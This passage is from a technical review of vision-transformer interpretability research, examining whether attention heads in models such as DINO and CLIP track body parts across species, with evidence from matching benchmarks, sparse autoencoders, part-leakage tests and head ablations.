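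The analysis then combines the three terms with the modes of each head, for DINOv2 and for a label-trained model. In both models, interactions that involve content make up most of the total. Heads fall into three types, which match content with content, content with position, or position with position. DINOv2 has a larger share of content–position matches than the label-trained model. A content–position head might respond to an animal's face mainly when the face is in the upper part of the frame, so in ordinary photographs it would be hard to tell apart from a head that follows faces anywhere.

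The paper leaves a separate category term to future work, so it doesn't measure the interaction between part and category. That interaction determines whether a preference carries over to new species. Measuring it would take little extra effort with photographs that have marked parts. One could compute $g \cdot z_j$ for every patch, average it for each combination of part and category, and compare the gap between parts with how much that gap varies across categories.

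### DINO keys that group by body part

In *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors*, Amir, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) asked a related question about whole layers. They compared DINO with a vision transformer of the same architecture trained on the same images with labels. They took ten photographs of each of five kinds of animal from PASCAL-Part and computed the last layer's key for every patch. They then plotted the keys in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar vectors close together.

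DINO's keys grouped mainly by body part, with the same part of different animals close together, while the label-trained model's keys grouped mainly by animal. In terms of the sum, part differences are larger than category differences in DINO's keys and smaller in the label-trained model's. This doesn't rule out part heads in the label-trained model, because a large category term doesn't change how a head ranks an animal's patches if it is the same for all of them. The plot also covers only 50 photographs, and t-SNE can exaggerate how separate groups are.

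Amir and colleagues found that position dominates the early layers and gradually gives way to content, with a mixture of the two in the middle. Keys and queries in the middle layers depend more on position than values do. Later measurements also show that position fades but doesn't vanish. Accuracy in the deepest layers is 20 percent, still far above the roughly 0.5 percent expected by chance for a grid of 196 patches. The centre-of-image and average-map baselines are therefore still necessary for heads in late layers.

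They also used the keys, without further training, to divide animals into parts. They clustered the patch keys from many photographs and used DINO's [CLS] attention to decide which clusters belonged to the foreground. They then clustered the foreground keys again, with one cluster per part. On about 1,500 close-ups of animal faces, ten clusters picked out regions such as ears, foreheads and whiskers in different kinds of animal. The evidence for this is example pictures. Position may have helped, because ears are nearly always near the top in close-ups of faces.

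Amir and colleagues used four clusters to predict the marked points on the CUB birds, with average errors of 14.7 to 19.6 on three subsets. DFF, an older method that uses no labels, had errors of 21.6 to 22.4, while the best method trained with outlines of the birds had errors of 10.6 to 15.0.

In another test, Amir and colleagues looked for the objects that photographs in a set had in common. They assembled 40 sets of six photographs from related classes, such as birds and aeroplanes, and compared the regions found with human-drawn outlines. The overlap was 79.5 percent when the regions were found using keys, 72.7 with queries, 69.2 with the patch vectors themselves and 49.2 with values. The test covered whole objects rather than parts, but the gap between keys and values suggests that a head may match patches on one kind of information and pass on another.

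The third test comes closest to following a part. As in the matching test of Walmer and colleagues, the task is to match a marked point on one object to its counterpart on another object of the same category, here by picking the most similar patch. With keys from the last layer, 47.1 percent of the matches were close enough to the true point. This rose to 52.3 percent with keys from two layers earlier. Keys did better than queries, values and patch vectors in both layers.

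That ranking doesn't hold for every model. *Similarity-Aware Selective State-Space Modeling for Semantic Correspondence* (2025) repeats the comparison for the last layer of DINOv2 and finds that keys match worst, then queries, then values, and that patch vectors match best. A head's attention to a patch depends on that patch's key, so good matching with DINOv2's patch vectors is weaker evidence about what its heads can follow than good matching with DINO's keys.

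### Matching body parts between species

If patch vectors share part information, someone who knows where a cat's legs are should be able to find a dog's legs by similarity alone. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Going Denser with Open-Vocabulary Part Segmentation*, used DINO in this way to train VLPart, a system that outlines and names the parts of objects. Labelled parts are scarce, so they copied labels from familiar objects to new ones in three steps:

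1. They compare the new object's [CLS] vector with those of objects that have labelled parts, and choose the most similar object.
2. For each patch $x$ of the new object, they find the patch $y$ of the labelled object with the most similar vector.
3. They give $x$ the part label of $y$.

In one experiment, the labelled animals included cats, cows, horses and sheep, and the new ones included dogs. The copied labels then served as training data. VLPart scored 7.3 points higher than the baseline on the parts of new categories. The score is a common measure of detection accuracy that counts an outline as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

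The gain suggests that many of the copied labels were right, but it measures the performance of the whole system, not the accuracy of the matches. The first step also makes the task easier, because it pairs a dog with a cat rather than with a lizard. The second step always returns the most similar patch, so if a snake were paired with a lizard, any snake patch that resembled the lizard's legs more than the rest of the lizard would be labelled as a leg.

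In *SOCO*, Dünkel, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) measured how often the matches were correct, including in newer models. Their benchmark has 4,000 ImageNet photographs of 100 categories, 40 of them animals, with marked points that correspond across related categories. As in the test by Amir and colleagues, the method picks the patch most similar to a given point. A match is correct if its distance from the true point is no more than a tenth of the longer side of the object's bounding box. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for three tasks.

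| Model | Same kind of point, same category | Exact counterpart, same category | Exact counterpart, related category |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 43.8 | 30.6 | 23.9 |
| DINOv2 | 78.9 | 60.4 | 54.9 |
| DINOv3 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 49.4 |
| CLIP | 25.2 | 16.2 | 11.4 |
| MAE | 14.4 | 9.4 | 7.1 |

The first task accepts any point of the right kind, such as any wheel of a car. The other two require the exact counterpart, such as the front left wheel.

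Dünkel and colleagues conclude that models transfer matches poorly across related categories. The numbers also support a milder reading. DINOv2 loses 18.5 points when it has to tell repeated parts apart, but only another 5.5 when the second object belongs to a different category. It keeps 91 percent of its accuracy in that last step, compared with 89 percent for DINOv3, 78 percent for DINO and 70 percent for CLIP. (The pairs of photographs differ between the two tasks, so these ratios are approximate.)

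The last column probably also understates what a part head could achieve, because a head that follows legs across species doesn't need to tell a left leg from a right one. The closest test would accept any point of the right kind on an animal of another species, but the benchmark's results don't include that combination. Accuracy on that test would be at least as high as in the last column, because every exact counterpart is also a point of the right kind.

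The cross-category figures combine animals with vehicles, furniture and hand-held objects, which is their main limitation for the question of species. Animals have separate figures only for exact matches within a category, where the results are 66.3 percent for DINOv2, 56.6 percent for DINOv3 and 31.4 percent for DINO. Matching a car's wheel to a bus's may be easier or harder than matching a dog's paw to a lizard's foot. So DINOv2 and DINOv3 share a good deal of part information between related categories, but how much they share between distant species is still uncertain.

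### Features for foreheads and outlines

Matching tests compare whole vectors and don't show which directions contain the part information. A sparse autoencoder can help find them. This small network learns a long list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each patch vector from only a few of them:

$$z_j \approx b + \sum_{n} f_{jn}\, d_n$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_n$ is the direction of feature $n$, and $f_{jn}$ is the feature's strength in patch $j$, which is zero for most features. This sum resembles the five-term sum, except that the network learns the terms from data and nobody decides in advance what they represent.

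In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained such autoencoders on the layers of CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained with labels. They labelled 6,600 features by hand, 200 per layer, by looking at the images and patches that activated each feature most. Early features responded to colours, lines and corners, while object parts and whole objects became more common with depth. One feature in layer 5 responded to the foreheads of animals that looked quite different from one another.

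An attention head with a $g$ that pointed along this forehead feature would attend to the foreheads of all those animals. The feature is the clearest example of the direction a cross-species part head would need, but it is only one example. Kim and colleagues don't report how many part features work across categories and how many are specific to one. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled individual neurons in four vision transformers and found a similar progression, from colours in early layers to objects and organisms in late ones. Their label categories don't include parts, so their results don't provide these numbers either.

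Kim and colleagues also tested whether the features matter for the model's predictions. Their residual replacement model represents each layer by its features and estimates how strongly each feature affects the next layer's features and, through them, the predicted class's score. Starting from the last layer, they kept only the most important features at each step. On 1,500 ImageNet photographs, the selected features recovered 94.1 percent of the label-trained model's class score, averaged over selections of different sizes, while randomly chosen features recovered 30.2 percent. For DINOv2, the figures were 85.1 and 27.5 percent.

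The method averages each feature over all patches and skips the attention heads to keep the result readable. It can show that a forehead feature in one layer contributes to an animal feature in a later layer, but not which attention head, if any, carried the information there.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, built a larger dictionary for the last layer of a base-size DINOv2 model. It has 32,000 features, of which about eight are active in a typical token, and it accounts for more than 88 percent of the variation in the vectors. A sum of a few terms therefore describes these vectors fairly well. But Fel and colleagues doubt that this description is complete, because many features point in similar directions and nearly every patch contains some information about position. They propose instead that each vector combines mixtures of a few typical examples, such as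 a rabbit among animals and brown among colours.

In this dictionary, the features most useful for outlining objects respond to edges, whether on animals' ears, towers or the spines of sea urchins. This complicates the search for part heads, because an attention head that used such a feature could attend to the ears of cats, foxes and horses for their outline alone and be mistaken for a head that follows ears. Testing the head on photographs in which another thin or pointed part is just as prominent would show whether it follows ears or outlines.

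The other group, which Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" features, is active everywhere except on the object, but only if the object is present. When they removed a rabbit from a photograph, the matching feature disappeared from the surrounding patches. Information about the animal ends up in background patches, as with the high-norm patches described earlier. The vector of one body part may also contain information about another. Fel and colleagues warn that a map of where a feature is active may therefore mislead readers about what activates the feature.

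### A shared part code without a part head

All this evidence concerns the representation as a whole rather than any single attention head. Amir and colleagues used the keys of all the heads in a layer together, Dünkel and colleagues ran their matching tests on full patch vectors, and the dictionaries describe the vectors that pass between layers.

A model can represent parts consistently across species without having an attention head for any of them. Suppose one attention head attends equally to an animal's head and legs, and another attends equally to its head and back. Neither singles out the animal's head, but that part contributes to both outputs, and later layers can combine them. Training rewards only the final result, and the attention heads can divide the work in many ways that produce the same result. For example, the frozen vectors in Ramachandram's bird model, described earlier,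 distinguished the parts, but most queries missed their named part until training included marked photographs.

If an attention head follows a part in species that were not used to select the head or train the model, a lookup table is unlikely to explain it, and the patches of that part very probably share a feature that the head's keys encode.

An attention head's output is a weighted average of values, so its possible outputs fill a region whose corners are values. Fel and colleagues prove that when a layer adds up its heads' outputs, different sets of regions can produce exactly the same set of vectors, just as different pairs of numbers can have the same sum. Even a complete description of the final vectors would therefore not be enough to tell which head contributed the information about beaks or legs. Finding that out requires the attention weights and outputs of the individual heads.

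## Whether the attended part is what the head contributes

An attention map shows where a head draws information from, but not what the head passes on or whether the model's output depends on it. A head might attend to a bird's wing in every photograph but pass on the colour of the breast, because earlier layers have copied that colour into the wing's patches. Or it might pass on the wing's pattern to a classifier that doesn't use it.

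### Wing patches with information about the bird's head

Patches exchange information in every attention layer, so by the last layer the vector of a wing patch may describe much more than the wing. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the vector for one part reveals about the other parts of the same object, and calls this leakage.

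They divided each object into regions with PDiscoFormer, which finds recurring parts without part labels. They then matched the regions to named parts, for instance by checking which marked points fell inside them. For each region, they computed one vector and trained a linear classifier to predict the object's attributes from that vector alone. For the CUB birds, they used 248 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a blue wing, grouped under seven parts. If the wing's vector describes only the wing, it should predict the shape of the bill much worse than the head's vector does.

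Part specificity measures this difference. Let $K_g^+$ be the regions that match part $g$, and $K_g^-$ all the other regions. The mean average precision $\text{mAP}_g^k$ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the vector of region $k$ predicts the attributes of part $g$. The part specificity of $g$ is

$$\text{PS}_g = \frac{1}{|K_g^+|}\sum_{k \in K_g^+} \text{mAP}_g^k \;-\; \frac{1}{|K_g^-|}\sum_{k \in K_g^-} \text{mAP}_g^k$$

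For example, the head region might predict the head's attributes with a precision of 0.40, while the wing and tail regions reach 0.38 and 0.36. The head's part specificity is then 0.40 − 0.37 = 0.03. A model's score is the average over all parts.

A low score doesn't prove leakage, because the parts of an animal are correlated. Many birds with a black head also have black wings, so a person who saw only the wing could often guess the colour of the head. To separate leakage from correlation, Aniraj and colleagues computed the vectors in two ways. In late masking, the model processes the whole photograph, and a region's vector is the average of the final vectors of its patches. In early masking, each region gets its own copy of the [CLS] token. Throughout the model, this copy can draw only on the patches in its region, and those patches can't draw on other regions. The copy's final state is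 the region's vector.

With early masking, the wing's vector can contain no information about the bird's head except what the outline of the wing region reveals. If the vector still predicts the head's colour, there must be a real correlation between the two parts. Correlations lower part specificity under both kinds of masking, but leakage lowers it only under late masking, so the gap between the two scores indicates how much information has leaked.

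Aniraj and colleagues ran this test on CUB and on CelebA, which has about 200,000 photographs of faces labeled for attributes such as narrow eyes or a pointy nose. The table shows the part specificity of five models.

| Model | Birds, late masking | Birds, early masking | Faces, late masking | Faces, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
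| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

Early masking scored higher than late masking in every model where both could be tested. In DINOv3 with late masking, the wing's vector predicted the attributes of the bird's head almost as well as the head's own vector did, and vice versa.

Aniraj and colleagues put the gap at about threefold for birds and tenfold for faces. The bird figure ranges from 1.2 times for MAE to 3.7 times for DINOv3. Even the early-masking scores are low for birds. They suggest this is because the colours of a bird's parts are more closely correlated than face attributes such as wearing a hat and smiling. DINO, the source of most of the evidence for part heads, retains 0.036 of a possible 0.056 on birds, so by this measure its bird parts are considerably less mixed than DINOv3's. On faces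 it retains only 0.021 of 0.260.

Late and early masking differ in readout as well as isolation, since late masking averages patch vectors and early masking reads the [CLS] token. This may matter most for MAE, whose [CLS] token can be a placeholder, as Walmer and colleagues noted. MAE's small gap on birds could mean that little information leaks in from outside the part, or that its [CLS] token summarizes the isolated part poorly. But the difference in readout alone would hardly explain gaps of four to fifteen times on faces.

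SelfPatch, which was trained with a method meant to keep patch vectors local, had the highest late-masking score on birds (0.047). Segment Anything, trained on object outlines, had the highest late-masking score on faces (0.094) but scored only 0.017 on birds. Neither model has a [CLS] token, so neither has an early-masking score for comparison. Both scored far below what other models reached on faces with early masking.

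### Leakage in chest X-rays

A finding in an X-ray, unlike the colour of a bird's bill, has no fixed place in the body, so Aniraj and colleagues used a different score for the CheXpert collection of chest X-rays. For each finding, they took the region whose vector predicted it most strongly and checked whether that region overlapped the area radiologists had outlined. The score is the share of X-rays with any overlap, averaged over the findings.

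With late masking, RAD-DINO, a model trained on medical images, scored 0.53, so in nearly half the cases the strongest evidence came from a region that did not touch the outlined area. Early masking raised its score to 0.62 and DINOv3's from 0.49 to 0.57. The gains were uneven. RAD-DINO rose from 0.40 to 0.90 on collapsed lungs but fell from 0.43 to 0.36 on lung lesions. All the reported scores for collapsed lungs are multiples of 0.1, which suggests they are based on very few X-rays.

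Aniraj and colleagues also trained a model in two stages. The first stage finds the regions, and the second predicts attributes from early-masked vectors. The second stage alone was 8.5 points less precise than an ordinary one-stage model on faces (63.5 versus 72.0), but only half a point less precise on birds (34.2 versus 34.7). So for faces, a good deal of the ordinary model's accuracy came from information outside the relevant part. Adding the predictions of both stages gave the best accuracy on all three datasets, but ran at about half the speed.

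The one-stage model also tended to find regions smaller than the parts themselves, often leaving out the hair on faces and the legs on birds. Aniraj and colleagues attribute this to leakage. The vectors in a small region already describe their surroundings, so the region doesn't need to cover them. In the two-stage model, a region that is too small loses information, and the best version learned regions that covered whole parts. A small, sharply focused attention map may therefore result from leakage rather than from locating a part precisely.

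These experiments used patch vectors and [CLS] tokens, not the output of single heads. In a base-size model, a head compresses each patch vector from 768 numbers to a value of 64, and its value matrix could discard the leaked information or keep mostly that. The patch vectors that a middle-layer head receives have also had fewer layers in which to mix information. One could test a part head directly by training the same linear classifiers on its output $o_i$. If the output of a head that attends to wings predicts bill shape better than an early-masked wing vector does, the head passes on information about more than the wing.

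### When the attention map makes no difference

In the extreme case, leakage would make an attention map irrelevant to the prediction. Chowdhury and colleagues show this for a simplified classifier with one attention head, whose output goes straight to the class scores. An ordinary classifier has a separate vector $w_c$ for each class $c$. With attention weights $a_j$ and values $v_j$, the score of the class is

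$$s_c = w_c \cdot \sum_j a_j v_j = \sum_j a_j \,(w_c \cdot v_j)$$

Now let every patch have the same value $v$, one that describes the whole bird. Because the weights sum to one,

$$s_c = (w_c \cdot v)\sum_j a_j = w_c \cdot v$$

and the weights have dropped out. The head could attend to the beak, the tail or the sky and the model would predict the same species. Its map might look like that of a perfect beak head, but it would be idle.

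Real values are neither identical nor purely local. Writing each one as the average $\bar v$ over all patches plus a deviation $u_j$ gives

$$s_c = w_c \cdot \bar v + \sum_j a_j \,(w_c \cdot u_j)$$

Only the second term depends on where the head attends. Suppose the first term is 5 for a red-winged blackbird and 3 for a cowbird, and attending to the wing adds 1 for the blackbird and nothing for the cowbird. The blackbird wins 6 to 3 if the head attends to the wing and 5 to 3 if it spreads its attention evenly, so the attention map changes the score but not the prediction. If the first terms were equal, the same map would decide the prediction.

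(A small second term doesn't prove leakage, because the average over all patches describes the whole photograph even if each patch describes only itself.)

In real models, unlike in the extreme case, the values for most patches probably still differ enough for attention to matter. In the tests by Darcet and colleagues described earlier, the species of a CUB bird was identified far less often from one ordinary token than from one high-norm token. If every ordinary token described the whole bird, the results should have been about equal.

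A related dispute, about whether attention explains predictions, predates these vision models. Paul and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Serrano and Smith, who substantially changed the attention weights in trained models and found that the predictions often stayed the same. This could happen because the attention is idle or because the model has several ways to reach the same answer.

### Classifiers that need their attention maps

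INTR and Prompt-CAM, the two classifiers with one query per class described earlier, rule out the extreme case by design. If every patch had the same value $v$, the score of every class $c$, with its own attention weights $\alpha_j^{(c)}$ and the shared vector $w$, would be

$$s_c = \sum_j \alpha_j^{(c)} (w \cdot v) = w \cdot v$$

and the model could do no better than guess. With 200 bird species, its training loss would stay at $\ln 200$, or about 5.3. To reduce the loss, the model has to give different patches different values, and different classes have to attend to different patches. Changing the attention weights of a trained model should therefore change its predictions, which is how Paul and colleagues answer the result of Serrano and Smith.

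This design lowers accuracy. Prompt-CAM drops from 78.6 to 71.9 percent on CUB, as noted earlier, and loses about five points on dogs and on pets, but less than one on Birds-525, another bird dataset. INTR scores 71.8 percent on CUB, 12 points below an ordinary convolutional network. But it beats that network by nine points on fish and nearly matches it on Birds-525, whose photographs are cropped closely around the bird. Paul and colleagues infer that INTR has trouble with small objects and busy backgrounds rather than with telling birds apart.

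Chowdhury and colleagues regard the lost accuracy as unavoidable. They think a model trained only for accuracy will find shortcuts that help it classify but reveal nothing about a species' traits, so an interpretable model has to do without them. The two-stage model makes this less certain, since on birds it isolated the parts completely and lost only half a point. However, it predicted attributes such as bill shape, while Prompt-CAM has to identify the species.

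The argument guarantees that the prediction depends on the attention weights, but not that it depends on what the attended patch depicts. Suppose a patch of sky contains information about the whole bird, as high-norm patches do. Its key could match the blackbird query whenever the bird is a blackbird, and its value could align with $w$. The blackbird class would then win because of where its query attends, as the design requires, but the attention map would highlight the sky. The same thing could happen with a wing patch that contains information leaked from other patches, and the map would then look convincing.

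Editing the photograph can show whether a head's output depends on the part it attends to. When Chowdhury and colleagues painted out the red patch on a blackbird's wing, the attention maps and the prediction both changed, so the contents of the attended area mattered in that case. A test for leakage between parts would edit a part that the head does not attend to. If repainting the bird's head changes the output of an attention head that attends to wings, while its attention map stays the same, the change must have travelled through the values.

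### What CLIP's heads write

CLIP places images and texts in the same space, which makes it possible to describe a head's output in words. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) used this in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* to examine what each head adds to the final representation of an image.

Since every head adds its output to a running total, the final [CLS] vector is a sum of contributions. Let $P$ be the matrix that carries this vector into the space that images and texts share. The direct contribution of token $j$ through head $h$ of layer $l$ is

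$$c_j^{\,l,h} = a_j^{\,l,h}\; z_j\, W_V^{\,l,h}\, W_O^{\,l,h}\, P$$

The attention weight determines how much a token contributes, and the remaining factors determine what it contributes. Adding up the contributions of all tokens gives the head's contribution, which one can compare with the vector of any sentence, such as "a photo with the letter V".

To check which contributions matter, Gandelsman and colleagues first replaced contributions with their average over many photographs (mean-ablation) and measured how well CLIP still classified ImageNet photographs. Replacing the contributions of all the feed-forward networks lowered a large model's accuracy only from 75.3 to 74.1 percent. Replacing those of all attention layers except the last four also made little difference. They therefore concentrated on the last four layers, which together have 64 heads in this model.

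Their method TextSpan describes a head using 3,498 sentences about images, generated with ChatGPT. It picks the sentence whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output across photographs, removes that direction from the outputs and the other sentences, and repeats. The model still reached 72.8 percent accuracy when each head's output was limited to the directions of 60 sentences and everything outside these 64 heads was replaced with its average. The sentences therefore capture most of what the heads contribute to this task.

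The descriptions of some heads have an obvious common theme:

| Layer and head | Role | Examples from the top five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 22, head 1 | Shapes | semicircular arch, isosceles triangle, oval |
| 23, head 10 | Counting | six subjects, four people, the number 3 |
| 21, head 11 | Places in the world | Arizona desert, Cyprus, Seoul |
| 22, head 6 | Animals | soaring birds, dogs, a dragonfly |
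| 22, head 3 | Objects | legs, a jacket, a helmet |

Gandelsman and colleagues also name heads for colours, textures, letters and kinds of setting. None of the nine roles they name is a body part, though body parts do appear in individual descriptions. "An image of legs" is the first description for the objects head, but a jacket, a helmet, a scarf and a table follow, so the theme is closer to clothes and objects than to limbs. Another head's descriptions include "an image of cheeks", listed between a harmonious colour scheme and "vibrant vitality".

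This is weak evidence against part heads in CLIP. ChatGPT was asked for general characteristics that could apply to almost any image, so the pool probably contains few sentences about beaks and tails, and TextSpan can only select sentences from the pool. TextSpan also selects sentences by how much of the variation between photographs they explain. Nearly every photograph of an animal shows its head, so "an image of an animal's head" would explain little of the variation among them, even for an attention head that attends only to animals' heads.

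A head that always attends to faces would more plausibly pass on information from that region, such as the species, fur or expression, and TextSpan might describe it as an animal head. The label in the table describes what the head contributes, so the same head could still be a part head based on where it attends. To find out, one would have to compare its attention with outlines of parts.

The formula for $c_j^{\,l,h}$ keeps the tokens separate, so contributions can be compared in the same way. In one example, a head for places contributes to "Photo taken in Paris, France" through the patches that show the Eiffel Tower. Gandelsman and colleagues also added up each patch's contributions over all heads and layers, measured how strongly they pointed towards the object's name, and used the result to outline the objects in 4,276 ImageNet photographs. The overlap with human-drawn outlines was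 54.5 percent, against 43.8 percent for outlines from the attention weights alone.

Patch contributions therefore mark the object better than attention weights do, at least when one knows the object's name. Attention weights are at a disadvantage in this comparison because they don't use the name. The same calculation with "a photo of a beak" would show which patches and heads contribute information about beaks.

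### Heads without a clear role

Many heads have no recognisable theme. In the appendix to *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, for instance, the top five descriptions for head 4 in layer 21 are of dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and ancient castle walls. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such heads may have no coherent role, that the pool of descriptions may lack the right ones, or that the heads may have a role only in combination with others.

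Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, counted how many heads have a clear role. They used TextSpan to describe each head in the last four layers of six CLIP models, and had ChatGPT suggest a property that each head's descriptions share. They checked by hand whether at least three of the descriptions matched it. In the large model trained on the same data as the one above, 56 percent of the heads (36 of 64) passed. In the other large model 45 percent passed, and in the four base-size models between 15 and 44 percent did. By this fairly lenient standard, about half of the late heads in the large models and most of those in the base-size models have no clear role.

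These counts depend on the sentences and on ChatGPT's labels, so an unexplained head may still have a role that the sentences don't describe. A pool with many descriptions of animal parts might raise the counts and reveal part heads among the unexplained ones.

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* extends the approach to models that never learned from text, including DINO, DINOv2 and the label-trained DeiT. It automatically splits the final vector into contributions, then learns a linear map from these contributions into CLIP's space, where sentences can describe them. It again associates components with features such as shape, colour and texture, and ranks the components by their importance for a given feature.

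For part heads, DINO is the more interesting model because researchers have already measured where its heads attend. In the small DINO model, head 1 of the last layer covers 98 percent of the left eyes of CUB birds. Translating its output into words might show whether it passes on the colour of the eye, the shape of the bill or the species as a whole. The quality of the translation would be limited by how well CLIP represents such details, and CLIP was among the weakest models at matching corresponding points between objects.

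### Removing a head

Even a head that attends to beaks and passes on their shape may be of no use to the model. To test this, researchers disable the head and see what changes in the output, but what they learn depends on how they disable it.

One way is to give all patches the same weight, as Chowdhury and colleagues do when they rank the heads of Prompt-CAM. The head then outputs the average value $\bar v$, so the test removes only the effect of where it attends. Mean-ablation instead replaces the head's output with its average over many photographs, which removes everything the head contributes about this particular one. Used together, the two tests can distinguish a working part head from an idle map:

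| What the head passes on | Equal weights for all patches | Average output over photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Needed information from one part | Output gets worse | Output gets worse |
| Needed information that every patch contains | No change | Output gets worse |
| Information that the model doesn't use | No change | No change |
| Needed information that another head also supplies | Little change | Little change |

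An attention map looks the same in all four cases if the head attends to the same patches.

Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation to correct a known fault in CLIP. The Waterbirds dataset pastes birds from CUB onto backgrounds of land or water, and models tend to mistake a waterbird on land for a landbird. They used the TextSpan descriptions to pick out the heads for places and settings, then replaced those heads' contributions with averages. In the large model, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7 to 72.9 percent. Ablating ten random heads gave at most 57.7 percent in five attempts.

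So the roles of these heads were real enough to predict the effect of removing them. Removing random heads also raised accuracy, by ten points, so such experiments need a control. In the base-size model, removing the chosen heads raised accuracy from 45.6 to 57.5 percent and removing random ones raised it to 52.3 percent, so the gap between the two was much smaller.

Gandelsman and colleagues replaced only what the heads contribute directly to the final vector. Later layers still received each head's original output. A part head in layer 8 of 12 might matter mainly by supplying information about the beak that a head in layer 11 then uses. They name such indirect effects as a limitation of their study, and it is a serious one for part heads because the DINO heads that attend to faces were in layers 7 to 10.

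A corresponding test for parts would be to disable a head that attends to beaks, then measure accuracy separately on species that differ mainly in their beaks and species that differ mainly in their wings. If the head contributes information about beaks, accuracy should fall much more on the first group. A similar drop on both would show only that the model uses the head for something.

### Heads that stand in for one another

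Disabling one head at a time can also miss heads that matter. Suppose two attention heads pass on the red of a blackbird's wing, and each adds 2 to the blackbird's score, which leads the next species by 3. If one head is disabled, the blackbird still leads by 1 and the prediction stays the same. If both are disabled, it trails by 1 and the model predicts a different species. Disabling them one at a time would therefore make both seem unimportant, even though the model needs at least one of them to recognise the bird.

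Removing heads in pairs brings this out. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the drops in accuracy from removing each head alone, and $D_{12}$ the drop from removing both. Their interaction is

$$I = D_{12} - D_1 - D_2$$

If removing either head alone lowers performance by 1 point but removing both lowers it by 15, the interaction is 13, and the heads can largely replace each other. If removing either one lowers performance by 15 points and removing both also lowers it by 15, the interaction is −15, and the heads work together, with each useless without the other. An interaction near zero means their effects add up. With 144 heads there are 10,296 pairs to test, and even that search would miss larger groups of interchangeable heads.

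The results for CLIP suggest that such overlap is common. Madasu and colleagues measured how often heads share a property label with other heads. On their scale, where zero means that no two heads share a label, the six models scored between 0.34 and 0.54, and the two large models scored lowest. Two heads with the same label may pass on different information, since one may track red and the other blue, but they are natural candidates to remove as a group.

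The ranking method of Chowdhury and colleagues solves part of the problem because it disables heads cumulatively instead of testing each one separately. Once one of two interchangeable heads is disabled, the other becomes important and remains until the end. The resulting list of critical heads is sensible as a whole, but its members are somewhat arbitrary because a tiny difference decides which of the two is disabled first. A head that is missing from the list therefore doesn't necessarily do nothing.

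Changing a small, well-chosen group of heads can have a large effect. In *Head Pursuit* (2025), changing about 1 percent of a model's heads was enough to alter a chosen concept in the output. In a large vision transformer with 384 heads, that would be about four heads. The same approach could be applied to a part such as the beak by selecting all the heads that pass on information about beaks, whether or not their attention maps highlight beaks, and changing them together.

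### One head with several roles

A head may also do different things in different images. Anthropic warns in *HeadVis* (2026), a paper on language models, that what a head does on a narrow dataset rarely matches what it does overall.

The head whose descriptions range from dogs to castle walls shows how this could happen in a vision model. Someone who studied it only on photographs of pets might well conclude that it specialises in dogs, while someone who used only photographs of buildings might conclude that it specialises in old stonework. Either finding would be correct for the dataset used but misleading as a description of the head.

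Much of the evidence on part heads comes from similarly narrow datasets. CUB contains only birds, usually one per photograph. The DINO head that covers the eyes in nearly all of these photographs might also attend to wheels in street scenes or handles in kitchens, but tests on CUB would not show this. If the head does attend to such parts, the label "eye head" describes only one of its uses.

The problem affects ablation too. Disabling such a head on CUB measures its effect for birds, while disabling it on ImageNet mixes that effect with everything else the head does. To describe a head fairly, a study would sort a large random sample of varied photographs by how concentrated the head's attention is, then report what the head attends to and contributes across the whole range, including images where no part that people have a name for stands out.

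## Whether part heads show general visual features

If one attention head lands on the faces of a cat, a macaque and a goldfish, it is tempting to conclude that the model has a general feature for faces. That conclusion depends on an argument with several premises:

1. One attention head follows the same part in several species.
2. The part's area, its position in the frame and the way researchers selected the head don't explain this.
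3. The species differ so much that no single surface cue explains it either.
4. The model uses what the head passes on.
5. So the model has a general feature for that part.

Even if the controls described earlier rule out area, position and selection, the argument fails if the species share some simple cue or the model doesn't use the head's output. How much the conclusion would mean also depends on how "general" is defined.

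### Three senses of "general"

A feature may be general across the species of one group, such as birds, or across animals with different body plans, such as birds, fish and beetles. It may also cover both animals and artefacts, for instance the legs of a cow and the wheels of a car.

There is good evidence that a part head can follow the same part across bird categories, because one head of the small DINO model covers almost every visible left eye in 200 of them. The evidence is much weaker across animals with different body plans. The face heads that Yamamoto and colleagues found scored well on a mixed set of animal photographs, but the evidence for a species such as the goldfish is a single picture. Nobody seems to have scored the same part head on both animals and artefacts.

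A head that attends to cats' eyes and cars' headlights may respond to pairs of round, shiny things. This feature would be general in the widest sense, but it wouldn't be a feature for eyes. If the claim is that the head follows animals' eyes, cars are more useful as a check, and the head should attend to headlights much less than to eyes.

### Other reasons why one head could follow a part

The simplest alternative explanation is that the head follows a local cue, since the eye is a dark, round spot in most vertebrates. A head whose keys match dark round spots would follow the eyes of robins, horses and lizards even if nothing in the model represented faces. Testing more species doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because nearly all species share the cue. Painting over the eyes does, because a head that follows faces should stay on the face, while one that follows dark spots should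 move to a nostril or a marking in the coat.

Existing results fit both heads that detect parts and heads that detect general visual features. Fong and Vedaldi found that eyes mattered more than feet in all 76 kinds of animal they tested, but either a feature for faces or a feature for dark spots would produce that result. Yamamoto and colleagues found face heads with about a third of their peaks on people's mouths. Those heads respond to more than eyes, but mouths are also often dark shapes with strong contrast.

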